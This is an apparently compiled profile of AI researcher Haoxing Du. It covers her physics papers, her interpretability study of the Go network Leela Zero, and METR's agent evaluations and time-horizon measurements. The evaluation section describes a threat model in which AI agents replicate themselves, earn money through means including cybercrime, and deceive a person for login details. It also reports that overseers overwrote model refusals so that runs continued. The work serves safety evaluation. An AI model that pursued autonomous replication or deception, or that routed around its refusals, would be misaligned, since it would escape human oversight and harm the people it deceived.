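# Haoxing Du: career and research in AI evaluation

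## Career record: physics, Redwood Research, METR and later posts

Haoxing Du trained in physics and then moved into studying and testing artificial intelligence. She worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, on interpretability, which explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal computation. She then worked on capability evaluation at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI agents can do on their own. Capability evaluations test what an AI system can do, especially things that could cause serious harm. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop so that it can carry out a task over many steps. Since leaving METR, Du has worked on weather forecasting at WindBorne Systems and has written, under the name Susan Calvin Project, about monitoring AI systems already in use.

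Most of this outline comes from two short profiles. According to METR's staff page, *Haoxing Du*, she has a background in physics and did research ranging from the foundations of quantum theory to machine learning for particle physics. She then worked on interpretability at Redwood Research before joining METR. The page lists her as "Former Technical Staff" and states that she is no longer affiliated with the organisation. Because METR is her former employer, the page is good evidence that she worked there and has left, but it doesn't include the dates she joined or left, her reason for leaving, or any degree.

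The degrees and dates below come from The Org's *Haoxing du*, an undated, unsigned profile in a directory of company staff. METR's page gives her jobs in the same order but does not confirm any of the months, so the profile is the only source for the dates.

### Education and research in physics

According to her profile on The Org, Du has a BS in physics from Harvey Mudd College, an MSc in theoretical and mathematical physics from the University of Waterloo and an MA in physics from the University of California, Berkeley. The profile lists no doctorate. It also lists research at Berkeley Lab, work as a graduate student instructor at Berkeley and internships at Ripple.

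Her early papers offer a partial check on this, if they are hers. The automatically compiled bibliography *Haoxing Du* attributes five papers from 2021 to 2025 to one person, on subjects including gene histories, quantum correlations, language models and the weather. A program that matches names could easily have combined the work of several people. The biographical details are consistent with a single author, though the evidence is stronger for some papers than for others.

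The evidence linking Du to the earliest paper, in computational biology, is the weakest in this record. *Multiple Optimal Reconciliations under the Duplication-Loss-Coalescence Model* (Du, Ong and colleagues, 2019) describes Du in an author note as a Harvey Mudd student pursuing a BS in physics. That matches The Org's account of her first degree, but only The Org connects this student with the later METR researcher. The affiliation line alone would mislead, since it places her in the college's computer science department, along with the senior authors Ran Libeskind-Hadas and Yi-Chieh Wu.

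The evolutionary tree of a gene family often differs from the tree of the species that carry it. A gene may duplicate or disappear. Two variants of it may also both survive a split between species, so that their common ancestor is older than the split. A reconciliation is a history of such events that explains the difference between the trees. Each kind of event has a penalty, and the histories with the lowest total are considered best. An existing program, DLCpar, returned one of the best histories at random, and nobody knew how many others there were or whether they resembled it. Du and colleagues extended the program to count the best histories and sample them with equal probability. They applied it to 5,351 gene families from 16 species of fungi. Two thirds of the families had a single best history, while some had millions. Where a family had several, these histories mostly differed in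 minor ways. The team drew 100 samples for each such family, and in 91.8% of those families every sample implied the same tree of gene positions, meaning the same account of how copies arose at new places in the genome and vanished from old ones.

According to the paper and Harvey Mudd College's software page, Du and Yi Sheng Ong contributed equally, but neither source describes how they divided the work. The page, last updated in June 2020, lists the article as in press, and the bibliography dates it to 2021. By then Du had moved to another field and another country.

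*Postquantum common-cause channels* (Schmid, Du and colleagues, 2020) lists one affiliation for Du, the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics in Waterloo, Ontario. The paper is in quantum foundations, the field METR names, and Waterloo is also the town of the master's degree listed by The Org. The paper supports the place and the subject but not the degree, because it lists the University of Waterloo only for the first author, David Schmid. Du's other co-authors were Maryam Mudassar, Ghi Coulter-de Wit and Denis Rosset, all at Perimeter, and Matty Hoban of Goldsmiths in London.

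The paper concerns two parties who cannot communicate but whose results are correlated. The correlation must come from something in their shared past. In quantum physics, this common cause can be a pair of entangled particles, which allows stronger correlations than any classical cause. Quantum theory also limits how strong the correlations can be. Physicists often illustrate this limit with an imaginary device called the Popescu-Rohrlich box. Each party enters a bit and receives a random bit, and the two outputs differ exactly when both inputs are 1. The box reaches 4 on a standard measure of correlation, while entangled particles reach at most 2√2, about 2.83. A common cause strong enough to produce the box's correlations would be "postquantum".

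Schmid and colleagues built a framework for ranking such devices. Anything the two parties can do with local operations and shared entanglement counts as free, and one device is at least as postquantum as another if free operations can turn the first into the second. Earlier work had treated devices with classical and quantum inputs and outputs case by case, whereas the framework puts them all on one scale. The team proved that a type of two-party device can do more than quantum theory allows only if each party has both an input and an output, so no rival physical theory of the general kind they consider could beat quantum theory at teleporting quantum states. They also proved that every device on the scale has an equivalent with purely classical outputs, so experimenters could in principle measure how postquantum a device is without a well-characterised quantum measuring apparatus. They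 left open whether Popescu-Rohrlich-type boxes can generate every other postquantum device, but suspected that they cannot.

Du's third academic affiliation is the physics department at Berkeley. *Unifying Simulation and Inference with Normalizing Flows* (Du, Krause and colleagues, 2024) lists her with that affiliation and a Berkeley email address. Its subject, machine learning for particle physics, closely matches METR's page. She is the first-named author, followed by Claudius Krause, Vinicius Mikuni, Benjamin Nachman, Ian Pang and David Shih. According to the acknowledgements, a US Department of Energy contract supported Du, Mikuni and Nachman. The Department of Energy's record of the article lists Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory under that contract, which fits The Org's mention of research at Berkeley Lab.

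The problem is calibration. A calorimeter is a detector that stops a particle in dense material and records the energy left in its layers. Physicists have to infer the particle's incoming energy, z, from this reading, x. The usual machine-learning method trains a network to predict z from x by minimising the squared error. Such a network learns the average z among training examples with similar readings, so its predictions depend on the mix of energies in the training set. It also gives a single number with no estimate of the likely error.

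Du and colleagues instead reused a model built for a different job. A normalizing flow is a neural network that turns a simple random distribution, such as a bell curve, into a complicated one through a chain of reversible steps, and because the steps are reversible the probability of any output can be calculated. Physicists already train such flows to simulate detectors quickly, that is, to generate plausible readings x for a given energy z. A trained simulator therefore contains an estimate of p(x|z), the probability of the reading given the energy. To calibrate, the team held the observed reading fixed and searched for the energy that makes it most probable:

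ẑ = argmax p(x|z), taken over z.

No retraining is necessary, and the formula does not depend on the mix of training energies. The width of the probability curve around its peak also gives an error estimate for each particle.

The test used simulated pions, a common product of particle collisions, with energies from 1 to 100 GeV. The team trained ten flows and ten conventional networks on evenly spread energies, and another ten of each on energies weighted towards the low end. The flows had about the same bias under both regimes, but the conventional networks' bias changed with the training energies, and they were clearly more biased near the ends of the energy range. The flows' estimates dipped at 60 GeV, and the team could not identify why. The team also noted that independence from the training mix does not guarantee an unbiased answer for every detector.

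Du and colleagues first posted *Unifying simulation and inference with normalizing flows* on 29 April 2024, after she had left METR and before she started at WindBorne, according to The Org's dates. Physical Review D published the final version in 2025. The byline lists her at a university department, probably because the paper reports research she did there as a graduate student, though no author note confirms this. The byline shows that she took part and which institution she gave at publication, but not when she joined or left it.

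### Redwood Research and METR

The Org lists Du as a machine learning research intern at Redwood Research from August 2022 to February 2023, developing software for circuit discovery, the search for the parts of a neural network that together produce a particular behaviour. METR's page confirms the employer and the field but does not mention an internship. Du also wrote a post on the forum LessWrong about the interpretability of Leela Zero, a network that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level.

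She then spent a year at METR as a member of technical staff, from March 2023 to March 2024 according to The Org. The profile describes her work there as building evaluations for "dangerous autonomy" and fine-tuning frontier models, which means training the most capable models further for a particular purpose. The automatic bibliography lists two papers that fit this employment, one from 2023 on language-model agents and one from March 2025 on the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The second appeared a year after her listed departure, but that doesn't show that she was still on staff.

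When Du joined METR, it was called ARC Evals. It began as the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human intentions. According to the index of forum posts in LessWrong's *METR (org)*, Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, announced a new "ARC Evals" report on 1 August 2023, and another contributor still used that name in a title on 28 September. By 26 December, Barnes was advertising for staff under the title "METR is hiring!". The new name therefore came into use in the last months of 2023, partway through the year The Org gives for Du's employment. The titles do not show when METR separated from the Alignment Research Center, which may have happened at a different time.

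Later biographies tend to use the name METR for periods when the team was still called ARC Evals. MATS's *Lawrence Chan*, a profile on the site of a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes Chan as "currently working at METR" as of January 2023, months before the team changed its name. The Org's entry for Du likewise lists her at METR in March 2023. Like Du, Chan came to Barnes's team from Redwood Research, where he had worked on interpretability and adversarial training. Neither profile explains why Du made the move.

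### After METR

According to The Org's profile, Du next became a technical program manager and machine learning engineer at WindBorne Systems in July 2024 and worked on the company's forecasting model, WeatherMesh. The bibliography lists a March 2025 WeatherMesh paper under her name, which supports the profile's account of her employer and the subject of her work.

In an undated LessWrong post, Du writes as part of the Susan Calvin Project, which aims "to detect AI misbehaviors and incidents". She argues for real-world monitoring, which means looking for misbehaviour in AI systems already in use rather than testing them in advance. Another of her posts discusses a Go match played in July 2026, so she was still writing about AI two years after the start date The Org gives for her job at WindBorne. The Org lists that job as current, but the listing is undated and may be out of date. She may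 have left the company to start the project, or may be running it alongside her job.

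## Interpretability at Redwood Research: how a Go network reads ladders

Du published *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* on LessWrong on 1 March 2023. It examines Leela Zero, an open-source neural network that learned Go by playing against itself. She writes in the acknowledgements that she did the work during an internship at Redwood Research, which confirms The Org's description of the job. She is the only named author, but Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman, residents in a Redwood programme called REMIX, contributed to the part on ladders, a common Go tactic. Peter Schmidt-Nielsen taught her the game and suggested ladders as the subject.

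Du chose Go partly because of how Go networks learn. During self-play, the program uses Monte-Carlo tree search to explore possible continuations before each move, and the network learns to predict the moves that the search favours. The network therefore has to reproduce the results of looking ahead in a single pass, and nobody knew whether it did this by searching internally or by using shortcuts. Du also expected general rules to be more useful in Go than in chess, because Go has a bigger board and only one type of piece. Leela Zero's size was a practical consideration, since it has 47 million parameters, well under half as many as GPT-2 small, a language model whose internal workings researchers had already begun to study.

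KataGo, a rival program that Du returned to in a 2026 post, was probably stronger. But its developers give it hand-coded information about the position, including whether a move catches the opponent in a ladder, so there would have been little left to discover.

### The network and the ladder

The version of Leela Zero that Du studied has 40 residual blocks, which she also calls layers. Each block adds a correction to the numbers it receives instead of replacing them. Those numbers form 256 channels, each a 19 by 19 grid with one value for every point on the board. The input is 18 grids of the same size, filled with zeros and ones. Eight show the current player's stones over the last eight time steps, eight show the opponent's, and two indicate whose turn it is.

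The last block feeds two small output sections. The policy head produces 362 scores, one for each of the 361 points and one for passing, which become probabilities. The value head produces a number between −1 (a predicted loss for the current player) and +1 (a predicted win). In a real game, the program combines both outputs with search, but Du examined only the network.

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. In a ladder, the attacker reduces a group to one liberty. The defender extends the group by placing a stone there, which gives it two liberties, and the attacker fills one of them. The exchange repeats, and the stones form a staircase running diagonally across the board. At the edge, the defender runs out of room and loses the whole group.

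A ladder breaker is a defending stone that already lies in the staircase's path. When the ladder reaches it, the defender's group connects to it and escapes. One stone on the far side of the board can therefore determine whether the attacker should play the ladder.

According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the ladder is often the first tactic a beginner learns, but it has been a known weakness of Go programs. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022), ladders were the hardest of four Go patterns to detect in the activations of two networks, and one of the networks often misplayed them. Leela Zero can judge simple ladders without special help.

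### Following one stone through the network

Du's experiment used 50 pairs of boards. Both boards in a pair show the start of the same ladder, with Black attacking and about to move, but one also has a white stone (a ladder breaker) in the ladder's path. The correct move depends on that stone. The network's average log probability for continuing the ladder was −0.925 without the breaker, equivalent to a probability of 39.7%, and −3.375 with it, equivalent to 3.4%.

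To find where in the network the stone makes this difference, Du used activation patching. She ran the network on the board with the breaker and recorded its internal values, or activations. She then ran it on the board without the breaker, overwrote the activations at one chosen place with the recorded ones, and let the later layers carry on as usual. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* scores each patch as

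effect = (patched − no breaker) / (breaker − no breaker),

where every term is the log probability of the ladder move. If the patch leaves the log probability at −0.925, the effect is 0% and the place is irrelevant. If it drops to −3.375, the effect is 100%. A patch that brought it to −2.15 would score 50%.

Patching a component affects everything downstream of it, so the score doesn't reveal which route the information took. Path patching does. The technique comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small works out who received something in a sentence such as "Mary gave an apple to". Du also took from that study the idea of concentrating on one narrow, rule-like task. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, a Redwood paper from the month after Du's post, illustrate the method with a network of two layers,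 f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to its input. Written out in full, the network computes

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

All four x's are normally the same input, but each belongs to a different path through the network, and the researcher can change one without changing the others. Suppose the input is the board without the breaker. Substituting the breaker board at x₁ alone measures the direct effect of f₀ on the output, while substituting it at x₃ alone measures the effect of f₀ through f₁. Ordinary activation patching of f₀ would change both paths at once.

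Leela Zero doesn't quite have this form, because after each addition it sets all negative numbers to zero, an operation called ReLU. A block that computes f therefore outputs ReLU(x + f(x)), which is not a simple sum. At Arthur Conmy's suggestion, Du defined the function f̃(x) = ReLU(x + f(x)) − x, so that the block's output can be written as x + f̃(x). This doesn't change the network's behavior, but it allows the output to be split into paths.

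Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a way to test whether an explanation of a network's behaviour is complete, since finding a component that matters does not show this. The researcher states which parts of the network produce the behaviour and what information they carry, then replaces every activation that should not matter with one from another input. If the explanation is right, the network still produces the behaviour. Redwood preferred this to setting activations to zero, because zeroing can push a network into states it never enters in normal use.

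In Du's experiment, the test and the patching are the same operation, because copying one channel from the breaker board into a run on the other board is equivalent to running the breaker board with everything except that channel replaced. The effect score is therefore also the share of the behaviour that the explanation recovers. However, this is a mild version of the test because the replacements come from an almost identical board. The swap preserves whatever the two boards have in common, including the ladder itself, so a high score can show where the network registers the breaker but not how it recognises a ladder.

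### General findings about the network

Du first looked at how Leela Zero stores information in general. She fed the activations after each block straight into the policy head, skipping the remaining blocks. This is similar to the logit lens, a technique from language-model research. The shape of the position was recognisable from layer 0, and in her two example positions the eventual best moves stood out by layer 10. The output as a whole did not closely resemble the final policy until after layer 30.

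Information about a point on the board mostly stays at that point throughout the network, and information in a channel mostly stays in that channel while successive layers refine it. This makes many channels interpretable. Some hold the positions of one player's stones, and channel 166 gives the best moves. But the network sometimes clears a channel partway through and uses it for something else.

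Passing is a legal move with no location on the board. Du found from the weights of the policy head that the network keeps information about passing along the top edge and shifts some of its other features down one row to make room. The weights also gave unusual influence to the third row from the bottom, so she predicted that a position with attractive moves in that row would raise the probability of passing. She constructed such a position and rotated it to make four boards that are equivalent under the rules of Go. The network's other move probabilities were essentially the same on all four, but the probability of passing was two to three times higher on the board with the attractive moves in that row. The position was artificial, but this is some of the strongest evidence in the study, because Du predicted an oddity in the network's behaviour that would have been hard to find by watching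 it play.

The value head showed a different pattern. Evidence that the current player is winning and evidence that the player is losing form two checkerboards, offset by one column. Researchers had seen checkerboard patterns in image networks and attributed them to operations that skip or merge pixels. Leela Zero has no such operations, and Du could not explain the pattern.

### Findings about ladder breakers

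Much of the network had little to do with breakers. When Du patched each of the 256 channels across all layers, 104 had an effect below 1%. The other 152 still formed a very large circuit. A complete map would have required selecting from 10,240 combinations of layer and channel, compared with 156 components in the GPT-2 study, and Du decided that making one was neither feasible nor likely to be informative.

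Path patching between pairs of layers did reveal a bottleneck. The first five layers behave differently from the rest and have a very large effect on the output. Patching channel 118 in these layers (0 to 4) had an effect of 79.9%, compared with 15.7% for the next most important channel, 244. Applied to the average figures above, an effect of 79.9% would cut the probability of the ladder move from 39.7% to about 6%, and the patch changes only 1,805 numbers (five grids of 19 by 19).

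The channel also responds to the breaker about as early as it could. Each layer can pass information at most two points in any direction, and in Du's example the breaker is far enough away that it needs at least four layers to affect the ladder move. By layer 4 the channel already looks very different on the two boards.

Du had hoped to learn whether the network searches internally. Patching showed that the channels that seemed to play out the ladder move by move had no causal role in the behaviour. Because the network evaluates the breaker so early, she concluded that Leela Zero seems to read ladders with simple heuristics. The evidence supports this for the narrow set of positions she tested. Each breaker was a single stone, the ladders had only two starting lengths, and the main analysis covered one of the four diagonal directions. Bashkansky and Hayman found similar early channels for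 the other three directions, which the network has to learn separately because its design doesn't encode the board's symmetry.

Much of the mechanism remained unexplained. Du traced the formation of channel 118 to 154 combinations of layer and channel, but together these recovered only 31.5% of the ladder behaviour, about two fifths of what the channel itself accounts for. The channel also does not detect ladders. When she moved one black stone to remove the ladder, the network's preferred moves changed completely while channel 118 stayed nearly the same. Some other part of the network, which the study did not identify, must recognise the ladder and combine that with the information about the breaker. Some late layers also worked against the overall effect, possibly to stop the network from becoming overconfident. One reader noted that, with effects in both directions, even a score of 100%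 would not prove that a component was the only one that mattered.

### Comments from KataGo's creator

The most detailed response came from David Wu, the computer scientist who first developed KataGo, according to Scientific American. The commenter links to his own earlier experiments in a software repository under the name "lightvector", which Lantz says in *go lives* is a name Wu often posts under.

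In suggesting further topics, Du wrote that a player may not fill a group's last liberty unless this captures enemy stones, and asked how the network learns to avoid such moves. Wu pointed out that Leela Zero trained under rules that allow players to capture their own stones. Only the suicide of a single stone is illegal, because it would repeat the previous position. The correction does not affect the ladder results.

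Wu's remarks on liberties matter more because they challenge one of Du's reasons for choosing Go. She had argued that a strong network must have a general concept of how many liberties a group has, whatever its shape. Wu pointed to known positions in which Leela Zero fails to detect that a large group is one move from capture, which he took as a sign that the network has learned a collection of heuristics that usually work. He also doubted that it counts literal liberties. Expert players care more about what he called "fighting liberties", the number of moves an opponent would realistically need to capture the group. A group with two literal liberties can have three fighting liberties if the opponent must first make a preparatory move. The number can even depend on which enemy group the group is fighting, so a researcher looking for a simple counter in the network might not find one.

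Wu recommended studying eyes instead. An eye is an empty space enclosed by a group, and a group with two eyes is safe from capture. A network therefore only needs to count to two, and the answer means nearly the same thing everywhere on the board. He thought this would also help answer Du's question about why KataGo misjudges large circular groups, a flaw that adversarial programs had learned to exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* gives Wu's hypothesis that information travels around the circle and the network cannot tell when it has returned to a point it has already counted. The network could then count the same eye several times and treat a doomed group as safe. Du does not appear to have replied in the comments to Wu or to a reader who asked for her code.

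Later researchers did find internal look-ahead, but in chess, where Du had thought memorised positions might help more than in Go. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, June 2024) showed that Leela Chess Zero, which has a different design from the Go network, represents its own move after next and relies on it when solving hard puzzles. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), which cites Du's use of the logit lens, found that Leela's last layers sometimes override the correct move even when this look-ahead is working.

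## Evaluation studies at ARC Evals and METR

After studying the inside of a single network at Redwood, Du joined a team at ARC Evals that tested AI systems by giving them tasks and checking the results. The first of the two papers that list her as an author appeared as a report in August 2023 and as a paper that December. The second came out in March 2025, after her listed departure.

### Autonomous replication and adaptation

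In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) examined how close the AI agents of the time were to operating without any human support, an ability they called autonomous replication and adaptation. A system has this ability to the extent that it can make money, for instance through freelance work or cybercrime; buy computing power; install and improve its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and supporting software on new machines; and recognise a failing strategy and switch to another.

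The definition does not require a system to be able to escape from its developer, because the team wanted a threshold that would still be useful if someone had already leaked or stolen the weights. They based the threshold on self-replication because it makes other risks hard to bound. Once a system can copy itself freely, an evaluator has to consider what thousands or millions of copies could do over years, including training more capable successors.

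The team built four agents, each of which joined a language model to a scaffolding program. The program sent the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model could write out some reasoning before choosing an action, such as running a command. The program carried out the action on a virtual machine, added the result to the prompt and requested the next action. The simplest agent gave OpenAI's GPT-4 little more than a command line. Two more agents, one with the released GPT-4 and one with an earlier version, could also browse the web and delegate parts of a task to new copies of the model. The fourth had the same abilities but used Anthropic's Claude 1.3.

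The agents attempted 12 tasks. The easiest was finding a password in a file system. Harder ones included creating a Bitcoin wallet and installing an open-source language model on a rented server. Among the hardest were retraining a model to handle longer texts and obtaining a consenting student's login details by deception. The team chose tasks easier than autonomous replication, so an agent that failed most of them was very unlikely to be able to replicate autonomously. Passing them all would not prove that it could.

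Each agent tried each task once, for a total of 48 runs. A human overseer used written criteria to mark each run as complete, partially complete or not complete. Overseers also checked actions that could affect the outside world, intercepted messages to real people and played the recipients. When a model refused an unethical request, the overseer replaced the refusal with a statement such as an intention to make a plan, and the model continued from there. The study therefore measured what the agents could do, regardless of whether they would have agreed to do it.

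The agents completed their task in only nine of the 48 runs. All four agents found the password, two placed a phone call through an online service, two found an election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the BBC's most-read articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks. The BBC result may slightly overstate the agent's ability, because the team had developed its browsing tool partly on that task.

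On the harder tasks, the agents often began with a sensible plan but made mistakes carrying it out. In the deception task, one GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions, but it researched a different person with the same name, produced an unconvincing web page and eventually got stuck clicking the wrong part of a site. The Claude agent had to make its own scaffolding restart after a crash. It guessed wrongly where the program was, then issued a command that would have shut the agent down if the real program had been on that machine. Other runs failed because the agents invented results or misread error messages. More than half of one agent's uncompleted tasks ended in a repetitive loop.

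Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from capable of autonomous replication and adaptation. They cautioned that the tests did not set an upper limit on the danger from the underlying models, since better scaffolding or further training could produce stronger agents. As a possible example, the released GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than the early version, although OpenAI had trained it further for helpfulness and harmlessness, not for autonomy. They also did not think the results gave good assurance about the next generation of models unless developers ran more tests during training. The findings describe models from early 2023, which later models have long since surpassed.

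Du is the third of the paper's 13 authors, who are not listed alphabetically. The author notes list Beth Barnes as the corresponding author and give Paul Christiano's affiliation as the Alignment Research Center. They do not describe Du's individual share of the work, which is not public.

### The 50% time horizon

A dozen tasks with one attempt each can show that an agent is well below a threshold, but not how quickly new agents are approaching it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a scale for this purpose, the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. The March 2025 version was titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and the team later revised it to include newer models.

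The study used 170 tasks, which came mainly from three collections:

- 97 tasks from HCAST, a set of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning problems that take humans between one minute and 30 hours.
- Seven machine learning research problems from RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours.
- 66 new tasks of between one and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. The team needed these to measure models as weak as GPT-2.

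Humans made timed attempts at most of the tasks. For each task, the team took the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. The team estimated the length of 21 tasks for which it had no human times.

AI agents then attempted each task about eight times. The team counted every attempt as a success or a failure, using human performance as the pass mark where a task had a continuous score. For each agent they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near 100% on short tasks to near 0% on long ones:

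p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The fit determines β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the time horizon. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is σ(0), or one half.

Suppose, for example, that three people finish a task in 30, 60 and 120 minutes. The geometric mean is 60 minutes, so the task counts as an hour long. Now suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. These rates are equally far above and below 50%, so the curve crosses 50% midway between the two lengths on a logarithmic scale. That midpoint is one hour, which is four times 15 minutes and a quarter of four hours, so the agent's horizon is one hour. With real data, the curve has to fit well over a hundred tasks and will not pass through every point.

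The hour in a one-hour horizon is the time a person would need for the task, and agents usually finish much faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among one-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts new measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

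Kwa and colleagues applied the method to 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original version, reached 59 minutes, and OpenAI's o3 reached about 110 minutes in the revision. Across the whole period, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Growth seemed to speed up from 2024. Horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter but grew at almost the same rate.

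The team also compared samples of failed runs. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 repeated failed actions in 12 of 31 runs, the same weakness that had stopped the agents in the earlier study. OpenAI's o1 did so in only 2 of 32, but it abandoned tasks too early in 16.

Extending the seven-month trend gave a central estimate of mid-2029 for reaching a horizon of one working month (167 hours). If the faster recent trend continued, the estimate would be 2027 or even late 2026.

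Du's contribution is even harder to identify here than in the 2023 study. The paper has 26 authors in three groups, and she is in the middle group of 14, which is in nearly alphabetical order. The author notes list Thomas Kwa and Ben West as equal contributors, and mark Luke Harold Miles and Daniel Ziegler as having moved elsewhere after doing the work at METR. Du has no such note, although The Org's dates place her at WindBorne by then. She is also not among the 22 authors listed in the paper's references for HCAST, its largest source of tasks. She may be listed for earlier work that the study used, but nothing public confirms this.

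### Tidy tasks

The most common objection to the time horizon is that its tasks differ too much from ordinary work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls them contrived and unrealistic, while acknowledging that the team had been open about the problem. Kwa and colleagues had listed the differences. A program scores every task, no task involves working with or against other agents, and a single mistake rarely ruins a task. The environment hardly changes unless the agent changes it.

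To see how much this mattered, the team rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but performance improved at a similar pace on both. This is better evidence for the trend than for any claim about what an agent can do in an office. Even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so the comparison could not cover work that only a person can judge.

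In a reply to critics that METR published in January 2026, one of the paper's main authors accepted much of the objection. Developers can train models on anything a program can grade, so it is hard to build such a benchmark without overstating real-world performance. The author also warned that horizons differ enormously between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months, in software, mathematics contests and science questions. For operating a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

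### Human times

Every time horizon depends on how long people took to complete the tasks. Transformer describes these people as a very small and biased sample of the researchers' peers. They were mostly contractors with about five years of relevant experience, and METR employees provided the times for the shortest tasks. The January reply concedes that top engineers would be faster, but argues that consistency matters more than the exact choice of people.

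Familiarity with the work may affect how long a task takes more than skill does. In a small test on real problems from METR's own software, contractors took between five and 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of work by a capable newcomer than by an experienced employee.

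Another problem is that the team used only successful human attempts. A task that most people fail can look short if the few who solve it are quick. This would make estimates of task length, and therefore of AI horizons, too low. The team said it excluded failures because it would have been difficult to collect enough attempts to estimate how the chance of success varies with time spent on each task. A substantial share of the failures also seemed to have causes that do not apply to AI models. For example, the payment scheme gave contractors a reason to give up early and move on to other tasks.

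*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the effect of these choices. Including the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is good evidence for the trend, but the doubling time could be wrong if METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which the public data could not rule out.

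### The choice of curve

The logistic curve can also distort the result. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its official horizon was 59 minutes. The model failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve.

Failures on easy tasks have the opposite effect. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explained that the curve gives failure on a very short task a probability close to zero. When such failures occur, the fitted slope becomes shallower, which can move the 50% point towards longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. In the note, replacing all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes reduced its horizon to nine hours, even though the altered record was strictly better.

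The note also reports that, until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation mistakenly included a penalty that made every curve too shallow. Removing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Reasonable alternative curves would lower them by up to 35%. Random error in the human times probably inflates the highest horizons too. Correcting for it might lower them by about 30%, though the author could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

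According to METR, the choice of tasks matters more than any of this, and often makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on a handful of RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems.

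In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time humans need to complete it, instead of assuming a straight line on the logarithmic scale. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes, so going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Time horizons can therefore double at a steady rate without ability improving steadily.

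METR's main defence is that the slope matters more than any single horizon. The paper's longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as its shortest, so even sizeable errors in individual times have little effect on the long-run doubling rate. But the January reply also reports a concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that consistent errors in the estimated times could mislead METR about how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of the longest tasks have no human times.

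### Measurement in 2026

METR made the later measurements after Du left. The March 2026 note appeared two years after the departure date The Org gives for her. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the November update, has 11 contributors. Du is not among them, but three of her co-authors from the 2023 study are, namely Megan Kinniment, Brian Goodrich and Beth Barnes.

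In January 2026, METR introduced a larger set of tasks (METR, 2026), but models soon approached its limits. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra of METR reported a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon (Cotra, 2026). She did not take the exact figure literally, but she had expected a slower rise and her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

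The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models including GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At the original seven-month doubling time, o3's 110-minute horizon would have grown to only about 13 hours by then. The tasks have changed, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough to favour the paper's faster scenario over its central forecast.

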